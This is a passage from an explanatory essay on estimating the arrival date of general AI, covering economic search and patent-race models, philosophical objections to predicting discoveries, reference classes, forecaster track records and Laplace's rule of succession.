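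They also doubt how Bloom and colleagues counted researchers. The count was adjusted for talent using wages, but the best researchers are rarely paid in proportion to what they contribute. If software companies hired away the most gifted chip designers, the chip industry might need many more people to make the same progress, even if ideas were no harder to find. And a decline within one field doesn't show a decline overall, because researchers can open new fields, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

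In their reply, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit, but say their claim is that exponential growth takes more and more research to sustain. They also ask whether anyone believes the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. The reply is convincing on that narrower claim, but it leaves open whether ideas in the ordinary sense have become harder to find.

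The narrower claim has limited bearing on the arrival rate λ of a particular breakthrough. In Kortum's model, research productivity falls because each improvement has to beat the best idea so far, which keeps getting better. A breakthrough with a fixed threshold doesn't get harder to reach as the best idea improves, so λ per researcher can stay constant while research productivity falls. The findings do matter to a forecaster who estimates the rate from earlier breakthroughs, because if those were the easier ones, the same number of researchers would take longer to make the next.

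The Moore's law figures also show how thick a tail can be. Although ideas about chips became harder to find, an 18-fold increase in researchers went with a roughly million-fold increase in transistors. If draws grew in line with researchers, Kortum's formula gives a β of about 0.2, which means a tenfold improvement took only 1.6 times as many draws.

### Testing the most promising ideas first

None of the models so far includes the order in which researchers try ideas. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) focus on it in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. In their model, someone searching for a drug has a prediction of how likely each possible molecule is to work, which can come from theory, intuition or AI. The searcher tests the molecules in order, starting with the most likely, and stops at the first success or when the next molecule's probability is too low to justify the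 cost of a test.

The hazard h(z) is the probability that the test at rank z succeeds, given that all earlier tests failed. The probability that the first z tests all fail is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(z)). A better predictive model raises the hazard near the top of the list and lowers it further down.

Suppose there are a hundred candidates. Without a useful prediction, each has a 1% chance of working. A better model gives the top ten a 5% chance each and the other ninety 0.56% each. The table shows the results when a test costs either 0.5% or 0.8% of what a success is worth.

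| | No useful prediction | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper tests: chance of success | 63% | 64% |
| Cheaper tests: average number of tests | 63 | 51 |
| Costlier tests: chance of success | 63% | 40% |
| Costlier tests: average number of tests | 63 | 8 |

If tests are cheaper, the searcher would test all hundred candidates with or without better prediction, but with it she finds the same drug sooner. If tests cost more, better prediction leads her to give up after the top ten. Her expected profit more than doubles, but she is less likely to find the drug. Agrawal and colleagues give the general conditions under which better prediction makes innovation both faster and more likely, and note that it can raise or lower the number of tests worth running.

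In their model, the search can end without a discovery, whereas in models that assume a constant hazard, discovery is certain if the search goes on long enough. The hazard also falls as researchers work down their list of candidates, so a long run of failures makes discovery less likely. A new predictive model can suddenly raise the hazard again by moving a neglected candidate to the top.

The value of success also affects which candidates are worth testing. If success were worth a hundred times as much, researchers could justify testing candidates with a hundredth of the probability. Between two candidates with the same expected value, the best strategy is to first test the one with the lower probability and higher reward, a result that Agrawal and colleagues take from a 1979 paper by Weitzman. Researchers who follow this strategy will test some unlikely candidates early.

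Agrawal and colleagues designed the model for searches over a fixed set of possibilities, such as molecules or lines of code. They suggest that a model of combining ideas might better suit AI with human-like general intelligence. A concept missing from AI research may not be on any list a predictive model could rank. Better ranking would then not raise its arrival rate.

Researchers who can list the candidates still have to test them. Agrawal and colleagues find that better predictions may achieve little without more investment in testing. Researchers with slow tests do better to run many at once, while those with fast tests can run them one at a time and stop at the first success. Some laboratories try to make the second approach practical by having AI propose an experiment, a robot carry it out, and the AI learn from the result. If an idea about AI can be shown to work only in a very large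 model, every test needs an expensive training run, and the number of such runs limits d however well the candidates are ranked.

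## What do models of one awaited invention say about its date?

In search models, the arrival rate depends on the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. Economists have also studied the wait for a single invention, either taking its arrival rate as given or letting firms pay to raise it. One early question was how quickly to use up a resource such as oil if nuclear fusion might one day replace it. Nordhaus (1973) called such a replacement a backstop technology, roughly a substitute process with an infinite resource base.

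### Waiting for a substitute

In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) consider a resource with a known stock that costs nothing to extract. They assume that somebody will invent a perfect substitute, with a known production cost, at a random date.

The owner of a barrel can sell it at today's price, p, and earn interest at rate r, or keep it and hope for a higher price. Over a short interval of length δ, there is a chance λδ that the invention arrives and the price falls to p̂. Otherwise the price rises by some amount dp. If owners care only about the average return, some will sell and others will hold only when both choices are worth the same:

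λδ·p̂ + (1 − λδ)(p + dp) = (1 + rδ)·p

As δ shrinks, this becomes:

growth rate of the price = r + λ(1 − p̂/p)

Until the invention arrives, the price has to rise faster than the interest rate to compensate owners for the risk. With r and λ both at 5%, the price rises 10% a year if the invention would make the barrel worthless, and 7.5% a year if it would halve the barrel's price.

An uncertain invention is equivalent to adding λ to the discount rate only if it would make everything people hold worthless. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal had studied that special case in 1974. Menahem Yaari had found the same rule for someone with no heirs and an uncertain lifespan, whose savings are worthless to them after death. The general formula also applies to things that general AI might devalue, such as a professional qualification. If general AI would halve the qualification's value, its owner should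 add half of λ to the discount rate.

Energy planners had usually assumed a known date for the new technology. Dasgupta and Stiglitz show that no fixed date gives the right plan. Suppose the substitute would make the remaining stock worthless, consumption is inversely proportional to price, and r and λ are both 5%. The best plan is then to use the stock at a rate of 10% of what remains per year. If the planner knew that the invention would arrive in exactly twenty years, the best plan would start at 7.9% and use up the stock on the day it arrived. A planner who followed that plan because twenty years was the mean wait would have a 37% chance of running out before the invention arrived.

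Planning for a date 13.9 years away gives the right consumption today, but the stock then has a 50% chance of running out before the invention comes. The planner can stay on the best path only by moving the date back continually, so that it is always 13.9 years away. (This equals the median wait only because r and λ are equal in the example.)

Uncertainty makes the planner use the resource faster in this example, but it can have the opposite effect. If the stock is large and the substitute is expensive to produce, the economy will keep using the resource for years after the invention. An earlier invention then brings no benefit, while a much later one does harm, so the planner saves more of the resource.

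In this model, nobody uses the substitute until the resource has run out, because the resource's owners can always undercut it, so the invention can come long before its first use. Dasgupta and Stiglitz apply this to sixteenth-century England, where coal replaced timber after deforestation. They suggest that better coal mining, or the expectation of it, may have come before the deforestation and made it pointless to conserve the forests, whereas the usual explanation is that scarce timber led people to improve mining. If they are right, anyone who dated the invention by its widespread use would put it too late.

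Dasgupta and Stiglitz never give λ a value, and nobody in their model can speed up research. Kamien and Schwartz (1978), in *Optimal exhaustible resource depletion with endogenous technical change*, made technical change part of what the model determines. That requires an assumption about how research effort affects the date. Models of patent races also start from such an assumption.

### What money does to the date

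In the patent race of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, identical firms compete for a prize that goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm's spending determines its own arrival rate. If the firms succeed or fail independently, the chance that none has succeeded by time t is the product of their separate chances:

exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × … = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t)

The firms' rates therefore add, and the expected wait for the invention is one divided by their sum. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate.

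Loury assumes only that returns to spending eventually diminish. To get a date, a forecaster has to choose a specific relationship between spending and the arrival rate. For example, the forecaster might assume that a laboratory's arrival rate is proportional to the square root of its budget, and that $100 million a year gives a rate of 5%.

| Annual budget | Arrival rate | Mean wait | Chance within five years |
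|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 20 years | 22% |
| $400 million | 10% | 10 years | 39% |
| $1.6 billion | 20% | 5 years | 63% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2 years | 92% |

Quadrupling the budget halves the expected wait. If the budget starts at $100 million and grows by 10% a year, the wait is no longer memoryless, and the median wait falls from 13.9 years to about 10.5.

These dates depend heavily on the assumption that the rate is proportional to the square root of the budget. If it were proportional to the budget, $10 billion would reduce the mean wait to ten weeks. If it were proportional to the fourth root, the mean wait would be more than six years. The starting point of 5% for $100 million is also invented, and changing it would change every date in the table.

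The expected date also depends on whether the square root applies to each laboratory or to the whole field. If it applies to each laboratory, ten independent laboratories with $10 million each have a yearly rate of 1.6% each and 16% together, so dividing the original $100 million among them cuts the mean wait from twenty years to about six. That would make sense if large laboratories waste money through bureaucracy. But if returns diminish because researchers everywhere try the same things, the square root applies to total spending, and dividing the money does not shorten the wait.

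### How rivals change each other's spending

Competition can also lead each firm to spend more or less on research, depending on how it pays for that research. In Loury's model, firms pay once, at the start. Each additional rival makes the payment less likely to be worthwhile, so each firm spends less. The total arrival rate still rises, so the invention comes sooner.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, kept the race but had firms pay continuously until one of them wins. In their model, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. An additional rival still reduces a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time the firm has to pay.

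The difference can be large. The next table again assumes that each firm's rate is proportional to the square root of its spending and that the interest rate is 5%. In both versions, the prize is set so that a firm without rivals would choose a rate of 5%. The other figures are calculated from the spending levels at which no firm would gain by changing its own spending.

| | One firm | Ten firms, paying at the start (Loury) | Ten firms, paying until somebody wins (Lee and Wilde) |
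|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per firm, compared with one firm alone | 1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Total arrival rate | 5% | 28% | 71% |
| Mean wait | 20 years | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |

Real research involves both kinds of cost. A laboratory that builds a data centre has committed that money whatever its rivals do, but it can stop paying salaries if it loses the race.

Loury also found that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for society because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning. A race can therefore bring an invention earlier than a planner would choose, although this result does not count any benefit to society beyond the winner's prize.

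Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, modeled the race as a dynamic game and solved it for particular functional forms. Doraszelski (2003) points out a weakness her model shares with Loury's and Lee and Wilde's. All three assume an exponential waiting time, so what a firm has learned from past research doesn't affect what it does now.

If past research does count, a firm that is behind may give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes races in which a follower drops out if it has no hope of overtaking the leader, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Adding up the rates of all the firms that entered would then put the expected date too early.

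### Ten laboratories with one idea

The laboratories' rates of success can be added only if their chances are independent. Ten independent laboratories with a rate of 5% a year each have a combined rate of 50% a year, and a 92% chance that at least one succeeds within five years. The chance is much lower if they all rely on the same approach and it turns out to be mistaken.

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound. A laboratory with a sound approach has an arrival rate of 10%, and one with a mistaken approach has a rate of zero. Each laboratory's rate still averages 5%.

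| Chance of success within five years | One laboratory | Ten laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory certain to have a rate of 5% | 22% | 92% |
| Each has its own approach, sound or mistaken independently of the others | 20% | 89% |
| All share one approach | 20% | 50% |

If all the laboratories share one approach, their chance of success can never exceed the 50% chance that the approach is sound, even if there are a thousand of them. More laboratories help only if the approach is sound, in which case having ten instead of one cuts the mean wait from ten years to one year.

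A single laboratory's prospects are almost the same in every row. A forecaster who knew each laboratory's prospects exactly, but not how they were related, could not tell whether ten laboratories together had a 50% or an 89% chance of success. Forecasters therefore learn little from counting laboratories, researchers or dollars unless they have some idea of how different the approaches are.

Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*, model two firms that can each pursue a breakthrough by a traditional or an innovative method. The firms share a belief about how likely the innovative method is to be good. Rivals who reason alike from the same evidence may well choose the same method, particularly if researchers move between them and read the same papers.

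Laboratories that publish their findings, or fail to keep them secret, can also raise each other's arrival rates. Their total rate may then be higher than the sum of the rates each would achieve alone. Loury's independence assumption rules out this effect.

### Breakthroughs and backlashes on the way to general AI

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, use a real-options model with random arrivals to study investment in general AI, which they equate with a potential superintelligence. A real option is the opportunity to make an irreversible investment later, which is valuable because waiting gives the investor more information.

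In their model, a firm spends a constant amount on research, and the cost accumulates with interest. At $1 billion a year and 5% interest, the total reaches about $34 billion after twenty years. At any moment, the firm can launch what it has developed and earn some profit, continue its research, or give up.

The profit available from a launch changes only in random jumps, which arrive at rate λ. Each jump has probability p of being a breakthrough, which raises the profit, and probability q = 1 − p of being a backlash, such as a technical dead end or new regulation, which lowers it. The firm launches when the profit reaches a threshold that covers both the accumulated cost and the value of waiting longer. After the launch, profits follow another process of random jumps.

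Write D for the distance to the threshold in log profit, u for the average size of an upward jump and d for the average size of a downward one. Gries and Naudé's formula for the expected time contains a further constant, carried over from a finance model in which values also move continuously. If profits change only in jumps, as in their own set-up, and the threshold stays fixed, the expected time is:

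(D + u) / (λ(pu − qd))

The denominator is the average yearly rise in log profit. The numerator is the distance to cover plus u, which is added because the last breakthrough usually carries the profit past the threshold.

For example, suppose profit must rise twentyfold, so D is 3. Suppose also that a jump occurs every five years on average, and that upward and downward jumps both have an average size of 1, or a factor of about 2.7.

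| Share of jumps that are breakthroughs | Expected time to launch |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50 years |
| 60% | 100 years |
| 55% | 200 years |
| 50% | infinite |

Gries and Naudé prove that the expected time is finite only if breakthroughs outweigh backlashes on average. If the threshold were fixed, doubling the frequency of these jumps would halve any finite expected time. In the full model, they find that the effect of jump frequency is "generally ambiguous". More frequent jumps move profits faster, but they can also make waiting more valuable, which raises the threshold.

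Gries and Naudé assume that jumps are frequent enough to matter but never say how frequent. Their history of AI includes two breakthroughs that started booms, expert systems around 1980 and deep learning in 2006, and two backlashes, one after a critical British report in 1973 and one at the end of the 1980s, when hundreds of AI firms went bankrupt. If that list were complete, there would be about one jump every seventeen years, and half would be breakthroughs. The expected time until arrival would then be finite only if breakthroughs were larger than backlashes. They probably were, given how much AI had improved by 2022, but four events are far too few to measure the difference, and Gries and Naudé do not try to.

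They conclude that general AI will take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, so a government or a very large company will probably build it, if anyone does. This is plausible, but the mathematics does not prove it. Without values for the research budget, the jumps or the profits, the model is compatible with a wait of either 5 or 500 years.

The date in these models is also the date of a commercial launch, which could be later than the invention. A firm that expects high profits might launch an imperfect and possibly unsafe prototype early. A government could delay the launch by threatening those profits, even if the system already worked.

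### Working backwards from investment

A forecaster could try to use these models to infer the arrival rate that would justify what people do. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, the forecaster could infer it from the price of the resource. If the interest rate is 5%, and owners expect the price to rise by 8% a year until the invention arrives and then to halve, they must believe that the arrival rate, λ, is 6% a year.

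Research budgets give similar information. In Lee and Wilde's model without a fixed cost, a firm expects to make money only if its own arrival rate times the prize exceeds its annual spending, however many rivals it has. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year to win $20 billion must therefore believe its rate is above 5% a year. If the prize is $1 trillion, a rate just above 0.1% is enough. Few people could say which prize is closer to the value of general AI, and a laboratory that earns money from its existing products has other reasons to spend.

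Even a correct inference would give only investors' estimate of the rate. Investors have no special access to the true rate, and some may have taken their estimate from a forecaster.

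## Can the rate of conceptual breakthroughs be estimated at all?

A forecaster who infers the arrival rate of breakthroughs from investors' behavior assumes that someone had a reason to favor one rate over another. Some philosophers deny that anyone could have such a reason when the breakthrough is a new idea, because they think predicting an idea requires already having it.

### Three arguments against prediction

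Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict society's future from laws of history. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population trends but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

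Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", but he admitted that this was not a proof. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a computer, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. In a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he still allows economists to predict what will happen under given conditions, and rules out prediction only so far as new knowledge affects the outcome. A breakthrough that leads to general AI would be new knowledge, so it is among the things he says cannot be predicted.

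Alasdair MacIntyre narrowed the argument to radically new concepts in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines two people in the Stone Age, one of whom predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, which leaves nothing to predict. MacIntyre's premises are that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what a radically new thing is amounts to inventing it.

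The physicist David Deutsch applies Popper's theory of knowledge to general AI in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. He begins with the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. From this he concludes that general AI must be possible. He also holds that only people can create new explanations, which they do by guessing and criticising their guesses. He thinks this ability differs in kind from anything existing programs do, and that nobody can program it without first understanding how it works. He therefore sees the missing advance as philosophical. He wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades.

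In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that to build a general AI, developers will have to stop training programs by defining a testable objective and improving the program until it meets that objective. He reasons that a general AI would have to choose and revise its own objectives, so developers would have no fixed test of its outputs to train it against.

The weakest premise is that we must understand intelligence before we can create it. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and Deutsch himself calls this the only known case of thought beginning. He considers evolving a general AI in a virtual environment, but objects that it would be immoral and that nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. Neither objection shows that the attempt would fail without an understanding of intelligence.

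Deutsch nevertheless thinks the breakthrough may be a single idea. Humans have the ability and apes do not, so the information it requires must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers from this that the answer cannot be all that difficult. But a short answer can still take a long time to find. A password of twenty random letters, for example, is one of about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities.

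If Deutsch is right, measurements of existing systems reveal nothing about λ. He holds that progress in AI is not progress in general AI, according to *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks. But he has accepted that some evidence would change his mind about a particular system. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reply to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution.

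### Knowing how often without knowing what

Popper is right that nobody can say today what will be discovered tomorrow, but his second premise is false if it also means that nobody can say how often discoveries occur. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year but knows roughly how many will. A patent office can estimate next year's applications without being able to describe the inventions. Even Popper's formal proof, if it is sound, shows only that a predictor can't have its own results early.

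MacIntyre's example also depends on how the forecaster describes the invention. His Stone Age forecaster could have predicted a much easier way to move heavy loads without specifying how it would work. Similarly, the word "television" was in use by 1900, but John Logie Baird did not demonstrate a working system until 1926. Mises Wire, published by the free-market Mises Institute, uses television as a counterexample to Popper.

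General AI has a description of this kind, since it is defined only by what it can do. Deutsch would object that nobody can fully specify what a general AI should do. But he shares Alan Turing's supposition that people will know one when they see it, which is enough for a forecast because a forecaster only has to recognise a general AI, not build one.

The insurer, however, has records of similar houses. Someone forecasting an unknown idea has to decide which past discoveries it resembles, and that requires knowing something about it. It might resemble a mathematical proof, a new branch of physics or a trick that makes an old method work. The less a forecaster knows about the missing idea, the less reason there is to choose one past rate over another. Popper's objection is therefore a good reason for great uncertainty about λ, but it does not make forecasting impossible. It applies to pessimists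 as much as to optimists, because someone who is sure that no breakthrough will come for fifty years is claiming to know that λ is close to zero.

### Simultaneous discovery

Two people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which would be rare if discoveries depended only on individual genius. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including the calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed. In 1961, Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others abandoned the same work when they heard of the result.

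Such cases suggest that discoveries depend on shared conditions. The telescope appeared in 1608, and by the end of 1611 at least four people had used one to observe sunspots. As with the smartphone, the arrival rate was zero until the necessary technology existed, and then high enough for several people to succeed within three years.

In *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton looked for a statistical pattern in 579 discoveries that were each made independently by more than one person. Of these, 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three, 18 had four and 8 had more. If the number of people who make a given discovery followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.7, the expected counts would be about 452, 105, 18 and 3, which are very close to the actual counts except for discoveries with five or more discoverers.

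That distribution also implies that about 35% of the discoveries within reach had exactly one discoverer and that half had none. Nobody can check the last figure, because no one can count discoveries that were never made. But Simonton's explanation of the pattern is plausible. Many people try, each has a small chance of success, and luck determines how many succeed. If so, an idea can be within reach for a generation without anybody finding it.

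The good fit supports a rate for discoveries of some broad kind but does little to predict when any one of them will occur. Historians listed only discoveries that had already happened and identified the conditions for each one afterwards. In 1600, nobody could have said that the study of sunspots depended on the invention of the telescope. Forecasters who don't know what general AI lacks are in the same position. λ could be high if the conditions for the missing idea already exist, but it is zero for now if any of them does not.

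The short gaps between discoverers are also misleading evidence that a discovery comes quickly once it is possible. After the first discoverer publishes, everyone else can read the result, which prevents most long gaps. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance are an exception because so few people noticed when he published them in 1866. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results in 1900.

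### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a rate for the present one. Mathematical conjectures are a convenient choice because they have clear dates for when they were posed and when they were proved or disproved.

In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected the conjectures it found on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them, then updated their status in 2020. Many were still open, and leaving them out would have made the waits look too short. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts an open conjecture for as long as it has lasted so far. At each age, the method takes the conjectures that have stayed open that long and finds the fraction that mathematicians did not settle at that age. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age estimates the share of conjectures that stay open beyond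 it.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the decline in open conjectures. That gives an open conjecture about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, a 6% chance within ten years and a 26% chance within fifty. The fit excluded the last data point, at 750 years, because no conjectures remained open by then and the software could not take the logarithm of zero.

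Bergal lists several reasons to distrust the figure. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimate too high. They may also be more likely to remember hard conjectures, which would make it too low. The second effect can be large. Suppose half of all conjectures are solved at a rate of 10% a year and the other half, the hard ones, at 0.6%, and that a conjecture becomes famous only if it stays open for twenty years. Then 87% of the famous conjectures will be hard ones.

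The fit also averages over centuries in which the number of mathematicians grew enormously. Far more people can work on a conjecture posed today, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that AI systems have begun to settle some conjectures, including one in geometry that had been open since 1946. Bergal claims only that the data may be informative to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics.

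Other classes give other rates. If every case has the same constant rate, a case that succeeded after t years contributes λ·exp(−λt) to the likelihood of the data, and a case still waiting after t years contributes exp(−λt). With k successes and a total of S years of waiting, the product is λ^k·exp(−λS). This is largest when:

λ = k / S

Four goals that people eventually reached took a combined 298 years of waiting. Britain offered a prize in 1714 for finding longitude at sea, and John Harrison's successful clock had its trial in 1761. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists detected them in 2015. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012.

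Three goals that nobody has reached as of 2026 add 212 years and no successes: electricity from nuclear fusion (counting from 1951), a vaccine against HIV (from 1984) and the detection of a magnetic monopole, a particle that Paul Dirac proposed in 1931. A final addition is the perpetual motion machine, which Villard de Honnecourt drew in about 1235.

| Reference class | Arrival rate per year | Median wait | Chance within 20 years |
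|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals that people reached | 1.3% | 52 years | 24% |
| The same, plus three not yet reached | 0.8% | 88 years | 15% |
| The same, plus perpetual motion | 0.3% | 225 years | 6% |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia (Bergal) | 0.6% | 117 years | 11% |

The first three rows are illustrations, since nobody drew the cases at random and the starting dates are debatable. Any forecaster who takes cases from histories of technology will overestimate the rate of breakthroughs, because those histories are mostly about things that somebody invented. Including failures corrects this, but the list of things people have wanted and never got has no natural end. Tom Davidson also had to choose among reference classes in his 2021 forecast for Open Philanthropy.

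A philosophical argument can help with that choice. If Deutsch is right that the universality of computation makes general AI possible, perpetual motion does not belong in the reference class, because the laws of physics forbid it. Four successes are also too few to fix the rate precisely. Even if they were a fair sample, a 95% confidence interval for their rate would run from about 0.4% to 3% a year.

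### What experts expected just before

Some famous experts have been wrong about a breakthrough just before it happened, so forecasters can't simply rely on people close to the problem. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* and, by his own account, thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a London street.

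Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, though people often tell the story as if Szilard had refuted him overnight. According to *The Times*, Rutherford called bombarding atoms with fast particles a poor and inefficient way to produce energy. Szilard's account dates from decades later, and the scheme he patented in 1934 still lacked a suitable element. He looked for one for years without success. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, and suggested withdrawing it. Within days, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had submitted their report of the experiment that revealed uranium fission. Szilard had foreseen the chain reaction, but he gave up on it just as the discovery it required was being made.

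Wilbur Wright made a similar mistake about his own work. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, gives the figure as a thousand years, so the exact number is uncertain, but he was clearly pessimistic. He had good reason to be, because their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. Within months, the brothers had built a wind tunnel and made better tables.

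These stories are famous because the experts were wrong, but experts have also been too optimistic. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, and power stations still can't use fusion. To learn from expert pessimism, a forecaster needs to know how common it is both when a breakthrough is near and when it is not.

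Suppose the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 22%, as it was with λ at 5%, and experts then say it is remote. If experts say this 90% of the time when a breakthrough is near and 95% of the time when it isn't, the chance falls only to 21%. If they say it just 30% of the time when a breakthrough is near, and still 95% of the time when it isn't, the chance falls to 8%. Rutherford and Wright are evidence that experts can miss a breakthrough that is close, but we can't estimate either percentage from two chosen anecdotes.

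### The record of AI forecasters

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

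They were not surprised that expertise seemed to make so little difference. People develop good judgement when they make many similar predictions and soon learn the results, but someone who predicts the date of general AI may wait a whole career for one result. Sarma and colleagues also name the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the field in 2026. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether events that a forecaster calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time.

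Forecasts about benchmarks and revenue resolve quickly, and lately most have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

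Todd forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on employment or GDP yet. Todd was scoring his own forecasts, and the results may depend on which questions he and others asked, but the misses on capabilities are too large for that alone to explain.

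Most of these questions concern trends. The closest to a question about a breakthrough comes from a December 2024 survey, in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that an AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. If the arrival rate is constant, a median of 2054 implies a rate of about 2.4% a year and a 4% chance of success by that September. The researchers probably had the rate wrong, but one success this early could also have happened by chance if they had it right.

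Todd attributes many of his early mistakes to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. By the end of 2025 he had seen it continue, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

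## What does the absence of a breakthrough so far tell a forecaster?

Even a forecaster who distrusts every reference class can use the fact that AI researchers have been trying to build general AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. Each year without a breakthrough is evidence against high arrival rates, because a high rate would probably have produced one by now. How much this evidence should lower the forecast depends on which rates the forecaster considered possible beforehand.

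### Ten empty years

Suppose the arrival rate is either 2% or 10% a year. The chance of ten years without a breakthrough is exp(−0.2), or 82%, at the lower rate and exp(−1), or 37%, at the higher one. Such a decade is therefore exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as likely at the lower rate. A forecaster who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to 69%, which is a small change given that one rate is five times the other.

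For any two constant annual rates, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between the rates times the number of years without general AI. It takes 29 such years to favour 2% over 10% by ten to one. Low rates are much harder to tell apart. If 2026 also ends without general AI, there will have been seventy such years since 1956, and they favour a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year over 1 in 300 by less than 1.2 to 1. Reaching ten to one would take almost a thousand years. The same seventy years nearly rule out a constant rate of 10%, because a wait that long would have had less than a 0.1% chance.

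### Laplace's rule of succession

Most forecasters would want to consider more than two rates. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any days were observed.

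For a breakthrough, the trials can be years, and all n of them have failed. A given value of p had a (1 − p)^n chance of producing that record, so this is the weight it now gets. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

Counting gives the same answer if the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

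*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) applies this rule to general AI. It starts the count at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which most people regard as the start of the field, and so has 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 is then 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 65/81, so the rule gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

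Davidson rejected this figure because the rule gives too high a chance of success when applied in 1956. Before any trials, the average value of p is 50%, so people at the Dartmouth conference who followed the rule would have given themselves a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The estimate is still too high after 64 failures, because failures are the only reason for doubt that the rule includes. It also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month.

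### A gamma prior on the arrival rate

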